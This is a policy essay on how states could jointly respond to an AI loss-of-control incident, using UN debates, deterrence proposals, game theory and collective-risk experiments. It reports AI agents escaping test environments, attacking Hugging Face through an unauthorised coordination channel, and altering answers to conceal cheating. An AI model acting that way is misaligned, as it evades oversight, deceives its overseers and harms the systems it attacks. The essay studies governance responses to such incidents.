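The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and its second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Its session on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France, which held the Council's rotating presidency that month, convened the session as a briefing, and the French foreign minister chaired it. Two months earlier, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from their test environments and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

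France had to explain why AI belonged before the Security Council. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, including for harmful ends. This argument justifies a discussion of AI, but it falls well short of a finding under Article 39.

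In *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026), Stanciuc quotes Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, as warning that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but have no convincing technical solutions. He said AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. Bengio also rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them, telling the Council that "the race is not a law of nature", and called for licensing of the most advanced AI. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he also wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared mechanism for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

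Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Xinhua reports that he asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to share information about emerging threats. Altman also told the Council that AI laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to a Reuters account carried in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

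Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-part programme. Countries would begin with narrow agreements that all of them could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. They would then need ways to evaluate the most advanced systems and verify that others were keeping their commitments. Finally, Amodei asked for global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying countries of incidents that matter to global security.

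Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, was the only one of the four speakers whose company had suffered such an attack. He suggested making it compulsory to share the full records of what an AI agent did. Unlike the larger companies, he also warned against frightening, science-fiction accounts of AI and feared a world in which only a few companies and countries held powerful AI.

All four speakers asked for better ways to disclose incidents, which would help with detection, verification and notification. None of the requests in these reports would let anyone outside D order its data centre to close. Licensing comes closest, since a regulator that grants a licence can usually withdraw it, but a licence from A's regulator would have no force in D without D's agreement.

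Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the companies' stark warning to governments that companies could not be left to prevent disaster alone. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), he promised to make control of AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, and to seek a single set of global standards. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had announced the plan to the General Assembly the day before. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reports that Burnham said the standards should give governments the transparency and access they need to prepare better. That would help D's officials check A's account of an incident. But the G20 has no treaty and no power to bind its members, so the plan depends on persuading them.

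France asked for common rules on AI while preparing to manage without them. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI with the atom at the start of the nuclear age and said that the international community must regulate it to gain its benefits and avoid the worst. The day before, President Emmanuel Macron had told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and language models and be able to audit the systems it uses, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

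Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control did not justify pausing AI or setting up new global institutions to restrain it, and that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in AI's benefits, according to ABC News. He also warned, in a passage quoted by the Center on International Cooperation, that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Kratsios had already told the Council in 2025 that the United States totally rejected centralised control by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly much the same the day before the 2026 session.

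China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported a leading role for the UN. According to 东南网's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he also called in the speech for better emergency response and cooperation across borders, which is close to what a joint response needs. But he defended each country's right to choose its own AI systems and attacked exclusive technological blocs. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that at another Council debate, on 24 November, Fu opposed using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty. A government with these views seems very unlikely to accept a foreign order to close a Chinese data centre.

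The Council cannot create a binding AI regime while the United States opposes it, even if the other 14 members support one. Kratsios's words leave room for smaller arrangements, and the United States and China have made a narrow deal on AI incidents. Other countries could also form a coalition without either of them. Norway and Finland launched an initiative on international control of AI the same week, which more than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*. Such a coalition could share warnings and prepare its own data centres for a shutdown, but it would not control most of the world's advanced chips.

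### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly established two bodies devoted to AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. Its main task is to produce an annual policy-relevant summary of existing research, without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where all governments can discuss the subject with companies, researchers and civil society. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

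The panel can give all countries the same evidence to start from. This matters most to a country like D, which has few experts of its own and good reason to distrust A's experts. The panel can also work faster than its annual cycle suggests. It had published a brief by the time the General Assembly opened in September 2026, explaining how OpenAI's agents had coordinated their attack on Hugging Face through an unauthorised message board. But the panel has no power to demand a company's logs, inspect a data centre or declare an emergency. In the four-country case, it could read the evidence only if the firms or governments handed it over.

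The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva in July 2026. It produced a non-binding 18-page summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the Dialogue's central difficulty is that including every country gives it legitimacy but makes it hard for members to agree on anything of substance. The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Dialogue cannot manage an emergency by meeting two days a year, but its members could agree in advance on what would count as an emergency.

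António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wants both bodies to lead to something stronger. On 24 November 2026, he asked the Council for common baselines for the most advanced systems, common methods of verifying risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026) gives the deadline as one year. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) also argue for a system centred on the UN, on the grounds that no country can constrain AI alone or escape its effects. Both points are true and explain why countries need such a system, but they don't show how to get a reluctant great power to join.

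Connecting existing bodies would be an easier improvement. The Center on International Cooperation recommends regular AI briefings for the Security Council, since the permanent members do not agree enough to create a new body. If the panel's experts gave those briefings, the Council would at least already know its advisers when a crisis came.

### Helping themselves by threatening sabotage

Without an authority to rely on, states look after themselves, which Waltz called self-help. They arm, form alliances, and try not to depend on rivals. Macron's call for every region to build its own models is a mild example. In the four-country case, A, B and C could lawfully stop trading with D, block network traffic from D at their own borders, or offer to supply D's hospitals with power and computers while the site was off. The offer might well achieve more than threats to cut off trade or traffic,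 because it would remove D's main reason for refusing to turn the site off.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a much harsher form of self-help. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now head of AI at Meta. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can still destroy the other after absorbing a first strike.

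Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if a state sees a rival close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, it has a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may gain overwhelming power, and if it loses control, everybody is in danger. They think AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage because they depend on large, visible data centres. Each government knows that its rivals can sabotage its project, so it has less to gain from racing ahead.

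Sabotage could escalate in stages. A state would first spy on the project, then use hackers or insiders to secretly spoil its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the site. To keep the arrangement stable, the three recommend that governments tell each other what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, and accept some inspection so that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake. They believe great powers are already in roughly this position, whether or not they acknowledge it.

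MAIM is attractive because it requires no world authority and little trust. It might also give governments a selfish reason to accept inspectors, since a state that can prove its project is safe is less likely to lose it to sabotage. But critics have found serious weaknesses in the proposal.

Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that states could not reliably see how close a rival was to superintelligence. A missile launch is unmistakable, but an AI project can leap ahead because of a better algorithm, which satellites cannot detect. A government might therefore attack a project that was years from success or miss one that was weeks away.

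Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under mutual assured destruction, a country that is not under attack can safely do nothing, but under MAIM it has to strike first, on uncertain evidence. Its rival may have nuclear weapons and may not believe that the country would dare to strike.

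Sabotage may also fail, or make things worse. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later found that it drove Saddam Hussein to replace a hesitant weapons programme with a determined, secret one. An AI developer could recover more easily than Iraq could, since it can keep copies of its model in several places.

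MAIM's greatest drawback for a joint response is probably that it discourages warnings. To warn other states, A must admit that it has lost control of a system. If A's rivals have promised to attack dangerous AI projects, that admission could lead to a missile strike on A's data centres, so A has a reason to stay silent and try to fix the problem alone. Threatening a government would also not deter an AI system that had already escaped. MAIM is therefore a poor plan for handling an incident, though it might slow a race between large projects that everybody can see.

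### The case for and against a stronger world authority

If anarchy causes these problems, ending it might solve them. A singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a world order that can act as one agent, would end it completely. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom says that a singleton must be strong enough to defeat any threat to its supremacy, and that it could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. A singleton could forbid an arms race and enforce the ban. In the four-country case, it could cut the power in all four countries.

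In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make, for instance by passing an electric current through metal between sheets of glass. Billions of people could have built one, some would have used it, and cities would probably not have survived. The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point produce a technology that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from doing terrible things, the world cannot reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and people have widely varied motives.

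Bostrom does not assert that the hypothesis is true, but if it is, the remedy would need effective global governance and, against some technologies, policing that could stop almost anyone anywhere before they acted. Bostrom illustrates such policing with a world in which everyone wears a device that constantly records them, and discusses how badly such powers could go wrong.

How much of this applies to AI depends largely on how much hardware a catastrophic system needs. If it needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, inspectors could watch a limited number of buildings, and a few governments could control them without a world state. If it could run on ordinary computers, someone would have to supervise hundreds of millions of machines, and Bostrom's argument for much stronger authority would be far more persuasive. As algorithms improve, a given capability tends to require fewer chips,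 so watching large data centres may be enough for only a limited time.

Wendt thinks that states can learn to live peacefully under anarchy, but also that anarchy will end. *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) argues that increasingly destructive weapons and the continuing struggle of people and states for recognition as equals will lead to a world state. In Wendt's view, only a state with a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence could give everyone that recognition securely. Wendt guesses that this will take one or two centuries, so even a reader who accepts the argument cannot count on a world state for an emergency in the 2030s.

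The oldest objection to world government is that it would become a tyranny. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred a voluntary federation of free states to a single power that had absorbed all the others. He thought that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, and that a world government would therefore become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy. Elsewhere in the essay, however, he treats a world republic as the ideal that states refuse to accept.

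The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), worries that a global despotism would not collapse. Past totalitarian regimes weakened partly because their leaders died and successors changed course, and partly because richer, freer countries showed their subjects and officials that life could be better. A world government would have no such neighbours, and new technology could help it watch its subjects and keep its leaders alive. Caplan's personal guess is that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years. Such a regime would itself be a permanent catastrophe, because most people would have lost their influence over the future.

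Defenders of stronger authority can propose an agency that could only inspect large data centres and order them to close. This would avoid much of Caplan's argument, since the agency would have no say over schools, newspapers or elections, but it would still have to overrule the United States or China within their own borders. If it relied on their consent, it would have the same problem as the Security Council. An agency with enough force to act without their consent could probably use that force for other purposes, and the limits on its mandate would hold only as long as people were willing to respect them.

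It is also unclear how states would move to stronger governance. Analysts at Chatham House, a London research institute, see a crisis as the route, but an institution founded during a crisis may come too late to help with it.

### Cooperation without a central ruler

States have options besides leaving anarchy as it is and forming a world government. The political scientist Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that self-interested states can cooperate without a ruler if they have institutions that make bargains easier. Even without an army, a standing institution gives members information about each other's conduct, saves them from negotiating from scratch each time, and makes a reputation for keeping promises worth having.

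Keohane's evidence includes how governments responded to two oil shortages. In 1979, revolution in Iran cut oil supplies, and the members of the International Energy Agency, a group of oil-importing countries, outbid each other for what remained, which helped to drive up the price. When war between Iran and Iraq cut supplies again in 1980, the agency urged members to use their stocks instead of competing for oil, and prices rose much less. Oil companies had unusually large stocks in 1980, so the agency was not solely responsible. But its members had somewhere to meet, figures they trusted, and a recent failure to learn from. So far, governments have little of this for responding to an AI incident.

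The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied people who share something that any of them could ruin, such as a fishery or an irrigation system. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes how about a hundred fishers at Alanya, in Turkey, stopped fighting over the best places to fish. Each September they listed the eligible fishers and the usable spots, then drew lots to assign the spots. Every boat moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. Enforcement was easy, because a fisher who arrived at a good spot on the assigned day would immediately notice a cheat.

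Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear membership, rules that suited local conditions, monitoring by people who answered to the users, and penalties that started small. The users also needed governments to leave them free to organise. Like the fishers of Alanya, the owners of advanced chips are few and know who the others are. They could inspect one another's sites and agree on mild penalties for late reports, such as losing access to shared threat information. Members would be more willing to impose these penalties than to go to war or impose a total embargo.

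Monitoring is much harder for governments than for the fishers, because a data centre doing forbidden work looks much like one doing ordinary work. The fishers also had more than a decade to get their rules right by trial and error, and a bad season meant a smaller catch. Governments could get some of the same practice by running joint exercises and treating small AI incidents as trials of the rules. They could then find out whether D answers the telephone before they depend on it.

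## How collective action fails when the danger is shared

The fishers of Alanya found a way to cooperate, but many groups with an equally obvious common interest never do. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) explained that a self-interested member of a large group does better by leaving the work to others, because the benefit reaches everyone, including those who did nothing. Economists call this free riding. Many political thinkers before Olson had assumed that people who all stood to gain from something would organise to get it.

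Suppose 100 countries could fund a shared team to investigate AI incidents, and each euro spent would prevent €5 of damage, spread evenly among them. A government that contributed one euro would save itself five cents. Every government would therefore keep its money, and all 100 would go without a service worth five times what it cost.

Olson allowed for exceptions. A large group can force its members to pay, as states do with taxes, or give contributors something that nobody else can have. A group may also have one member with so much at stake that it pays for everyone. If one country would suffer 30% of the damage, each euro it spent would save it €1.50, so it would fund the team even if the other 99 paid nothing. A subgroup could also fund the team. If the damage fell evenly, any 21 countries would come out ahead by paying, even if the other 79 gave nothing. But the subgroup then has its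 own collective-action problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out, and its members may resent the free riders.

Free riding mainly threatens preparation, such as training investigators and installing off switches, which costs money in years when nothing goes wrong. In an emergency, governments may fail to act together even when none is trying to save money at the others' expense. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on one another, helps distinguish the reasons for this failure.

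### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Two powers, A and B, are each building more capable AI and must decide whether to pause. Each cell of the table gives the value of the outcome to A, followed by its value to B.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. So A races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 1, when they could each have had 3 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because A would race even if it were certain that B would pause.

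The economist Scott Barrett observes in *International Cooperation* (1999) that when states play this game only once, with no authority above them, the common good suffers. Repeating the game can help because each side can punish cheating in the next round. That makes cooperation on a long series of small AI incidents more plausible than cooperation in a race that one side expects to win outright.

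Suppose that countries A and B each have a data centre running copies of a system that both consider dangerous. If both countries shut down their data centres, the attacks stop. If only one does, it loses a service it depends on and the attacks continue from the other site.

| | B shuts down | B keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| A shuts down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A keeps running | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each power would shut down if it knew the other would, so neither wants to cheat.

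But A does not know whether B will shut down. If A assigns this a probability of *q*, shutting down its own machines is worth 4*q* to A on average, while keeping them running is worth 3 whatever B does. A therefore shuts down only if 4*q* is at least 3, which means it must be at least 75% confident that B will shut down too.

If each power is only 70% confident that the other will shut down its machines, it expects 2.8 from shutting down and 3 from abstaining. Both therefore keep their machines running, and each concludes from the other's choice that its doubts were justified. Had each been 80% confident, both would have expected 3.2 from shutting down and done so, and their optimism would have seemed equally justified. The danger and both countries' wishes are the same in the two cases, and only their confidence in each other differs. A modest error in judging a foreign government is therefore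 enough to change the outcome.

The required confidence rises quickly with the number of parties. If four countries all had to act, and A assumed the other three would decide independently, it would need to be about 91% confident that each of them would act. With twelve countries, the figure would be 97%.

Nobody has measured these payoffs, so the 75% is an illustration, not an estimate for any real government. Some changes to the payoffs would lower the confidence A needs. If the other countries promised emergency power and computers to any country that shut down alone, raising that payoff from 0 to 2, A would need only 50% confidence. If A instead came to believe that leaving the system running was much worse than it had thought, worth 1 rather than 3, it would need only 25%.

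Which game describes an AI problem depends on what the parties want. The race to build more capable systems is a prisoner's dilemma if each developer would most like to be the only one still racing, but would prefer a general pause to a general race. Karnofsky believes some developers may not prefer the general pause, in which case an agreement to pause would not benefit everyone. Shutting down a system that all the governments fear, and that could keep attacking from any one site, is closer to a stag hunt. The game can also change during an incident. Once all four data centres in the four-country case are off, D might gain by quietly restarting its own while the other three stay off.

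A prisoner's dilemma calls for penalties or rewards that change what each side wants to do, whereas in a stag hunt credible reassurance may be enough. Barrett told Inside Climate News, in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, that countries want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute". That assurance could be as simple as letting one side's engineers watch the electricity meter fall at the other's data centre.

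### Barrett's five kinds of public good

A public good is something that benefits everyone once it exists and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Clean air is the usual example. In his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorts global public goods by what states must do to supply them, and most of his types correspond to one or more of the response steps.

| Type | What it takes | Example outside AI | Closest response steps |
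|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | One capable state, or a few | Deflecting an asteroid | Detect, verify |
| Weakest link | Every state, including the least able | Eradicating polio | Contain a system that can spread from any site |
| Aggregate effort | The combined contributions of many states | Protecting the ozone layer | Contain a system that needs enormous computing power |
| Mutual restraint | Everyone refrains from doing something | Not testing nuclear weapons | Sustain |
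| Coordination | Everyone follows the same rule | A common language for pilots | Notify, decide |

Detection looks like the easiest step in principle, because one country that spots the danger can warn all the others. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, adds that even goods one country can provide for everyone tend to be in short supply, since leaders would rather another capable country paid. AI is also harder to monitor than asteroids, because anyone with a good enough telescope can look for an asteroid, but B's government cannot get access to a foreign developer's logs just by spending money. One excellent laboratory could verify the facts for everyone, but the other governments would have to believe it.

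Notification and decision benefit from common rules. Once governments have agreed on what counts as an incident and on the threshold for reporting one, few would gain by departing from either, so the agreement needs little enforcement. Governments may still disagree about which rules to adopt, and some may want a definition that never applies to their own companies.

Containing a rogue AI system can depend on governments' combined effort or on the weakest government's effort. If the system needs most of the world's advanced chips to be dangerous, success depends on how many chips governments switch off in total, and a country with few chips can be left out, much as Monaco hardly affects the climate. If a few hundred copies on rented machines are enough, that small country matters as much as the United States. Anomaly notes that weakest-link goods give every state a reason to care about the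 stability of the others, because one failed state can defeat everyone's effort. By the same logic, one state has a selfish reason to pay for backup generators at another's hospitals.

Anomaly also criticises Barrett for stretching the idea of a public good to cover things whose value people dispute, such as a ban on cloning. In Anomaly's view, the idea is appealing because it refers to outcomes that everyone can readily recognise as beneficial. Stopping an AI system that is attacking every country's power grid would be such an outcome, but stopping one that might be dangerous, and on which half of D's ministries depend, might not be.

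### When everyone must act, and when anyone can

Weakest-link tasks become harder with every additional participant. If twelve operators must each switch off their copies of a system, and each independently complies with probability 0.9, the probability that all twelve comply is 0.9^12, or about 28%. For a 90% chance that all twelve comply, each operator would have to be about 99.1% reliable.

The multiplication assumes that the operators are independent, so that whether one complies is unrelated to whether another does. But real operators use the same suppliers, receive the same order and watch one another. If they always all complied or all failed together, the chance that every operator complied would be 90%. If exactly one or two failed every time, but not always the same ones, it would be zero. Knowing that each operator is 90% reliable is therefore little help in predicting how the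 group will perform unless we also know why operators fail. A second attempt would help more after an accidental failure, such as a missed message, than after a deliberate refusal.

Some actions have the opposite structure, because one actor can take them alone. A single government could bomb a foreign data centre, or release the untested programs that Vermeer considers for hunting down a rogue AI. Suppose such a step would be a mistake, and each of the ten actors able to take it has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This also assumes that their errors are independent. The risk would be only 5% if all ten always erred together, and 50% if no two ever did.

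In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) points out that the losing bidders may include everyone else in the world with an interest in the item, all of whom thought it was worth less than the winner paid.

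In Bostrom and colleagues' model, every actor wants to take a step only if it would benefit everyone, and each estimates that benefit with a random error. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, even if most are close to the truth. If the step's true value is −1 and the typical error (one standard deviation) is 1, a lone actor wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one does is about half, even if none of them is selfish, reckless or biased on average.

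A rabbit release in Australia shows how this can happen. Many landowners could have introduced wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859, Thomas Austin imported at most a couple of dozen, reportedly believing they could do little harm. Their descendants devastated large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues treat vetoes as the reverse of the same problem. When any one actor can block a joint action, the actor with the most pessimistic estimate of its value decides the outcome. A permanent member of the Security Council could honestly misjudge the evidence about a data centre and block a resolution that the other 14 members rightly supported. In an emergency, actors can therefore take drastic steps alone too often and joint steps too rarely.

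One remedy they discuss is for actors to share their evidence before deciding. If that is impossible, each can require a larger expected benefit before acting, and that threshold should rise with the number of others who could have acted but did not. Actors can also defer to a group decision, even if they privately disagree with it. If errors are independent, a majority vote among the ten actors above would wrongly approve the drastic step only about three times in a million.

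A majority rule would also block some actions that were needed. If the step were right and each actor had a 60% chance of seeing that, there would be a 37% chance that fewer than six of the ten voted for it. Requiring only a second government to agree looks like a better compromise. It would reduce the risk of a mistaken step from 40% to about 9%, and almost never prevent a necessary one. These figures also assume independence, so the second government should have its own experts and evidence. An ally that relied on the first government's intelligence report would add very little protection against mistakes.

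Critics think the curse can be overstated. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse does not affect all agents, since sufficiently rational ones would allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues agree about ideally rational agents but doubt that people can do the necessary calculation, and ministers in a crisis would probably do no better. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people invoke the curse to stop others from doing things that might cause harm, and it defends acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar difficulty themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it.

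The case for waiting is strongest when a step would be destructive and hard to reverse. An official in A who warns B without permission also acts alone, but B can check the warning and discard it if it is mistaken. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a bad reason to stay silent about an attack.

### Why knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous

Sharing information helps with both problems, but it can be harmful in a race between developers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model assumes that finishing first matters enormously and that teams can go faster by neglecting safety.

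Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins.

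The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The result depends on what the teams know.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level, *s*. A team that cuts safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*, and its expected gain is this increase multiplied by *s* and *e*. But the cut also makes winning slightly more dangerous in the one race in *n* that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* is *µ*/(*en*). If that fraction is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

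If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful, while weak ones take risks. The strongest team wins, so a very risky AI wins only when all the teams happen to be weak.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead over the runner-up allows. If it is more careful than that, the runner-up finds it worthwhile to overtake it by taking less care, so even a very capable leader takes large risks when somebody is close behind. With maximum enmity, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, and therefore a 70% chance of disaster.

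The following figures come from putting values into the model's formulas, with *µ* set to 2. They show the probability of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | No one knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Risk is usually higher when everyone's capability is public than when each team knows only its own, but the reverse is true when enmity is low and cutting corners gives a large advantage. Adding teams generally raises the risk, except when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, extra teams make it less likely that a weak, careless one will win.

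These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes one race with one winner, the same enmity between every pair of teams, and no opportunity to renegotiate. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers effectively did not know their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. That description no longer fits well, since companies now publish test scores for each new AI model and their rivals read them closely.

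The result is a reason to doubt that transparency always improves safety. Common standards for measuring capabilities, which Sam Altman requested at the Security Council's September 2026 session, would also let every laboratory see how far ahead or behind it was. In the model, the harmful information is about capability. Rivals who read a report that an AI system attacked its operators would learn mostly about a danger that could affect them too, though they might also learn something about what the system can do. Governments could share such reports in full and let inspectors confirm that a project met safety rules without publishing its capability scores.

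Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also make trust, and therefore agreements, harder to achieve, an effect the formulas leave out. They recommend reducing enmity through joint projects and shared aims, and suggest that better coordination might let the teams agree to leave the dangerous equilibrium.

### Groups that paid to avert a probable loss

Economists and biologists have tested how people behave when they all stand to lose. The best-known experiment is by the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008), who called their game a collective-risk social dilemma. Students played in groups of six, and each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, every player anonymously put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, depending on the group,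 of losing everything they had left.

Ten groups played at each level of risk. Five reached €120 when the risk was 90%, one did when it was 50%, and none did when it was 10%. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later paper that reran the 90% version, also describes the main result as the failure of most groups.

The failures at a 10% risk made sense for the players. A player who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group went home with €20. In a group where nobody paid, each player would keep an average of €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at a 50% risk, and €4 at a 90% risk. Cooperation therefore left players better off on average only at the 90% risk, which makes those groups the best test of it, and half of them still failed.

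Those failures are less surprising given that the game had ten rounds and players could make up for each other's shortfalls, so a player could hold back and hope that somebody more frightened would pay the difference. In a simple stag hunt, each player would pay either a fair share or nothing, and the others would either all pay their shares or all pay nothing. Paying would then make sense for anyone who thought there was at least an 11% chance that the others would pay.

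A later experiment by Milinski and Stefania Innocenti found many people doing just that, according to the Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026). Some players reliably paid their share. Others, about 40% in this and other studies, paid very little and often went home with more money than those who made up the shortfall. While the target was within reach, it was rational for the reliable players to cover for them. The group collapsed only when too many people held back. A group's makeup mattered far more than how often or how severely it had suffered simulated damage.

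Groups do better when players can communicate. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, used a similar game in Australia but twice let players propose a group target and pledge an individual contribution. Neither was binding, but nine groups out of ten reached a known target. The comparison with Milinski's groups is loose, because Australian players who missed the target were certain to lose 90% of their remaining money, while Milinski's had a 90% chance of losing it all. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found better outcomes when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Communication made cooperative players more persistent when the group fell behind, but it didn't change how the real free riders behaved.

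### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The players in all these successful groups knew exactly how much they needed to collect. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when players don't know the exact amount. The researchers divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into 40 groups of ten, and ten groups played each of four versions of the game.

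Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. In the basic version, if a group bought fewer than 150 chips, a catastrophe cost each member €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount for themselves, but neither was binding.

| What the players knew | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average number of chips bought |
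|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

With a known threshold, a fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine players bought their share, the tenth could save €6 by buying nothing but would then lose €15 in the catastrophe. Everyone knew that every contribution was decisive, so the game was a stag hunt in which the players could reassure each other. In both groups that failed, one player bought far less than they had pledged.

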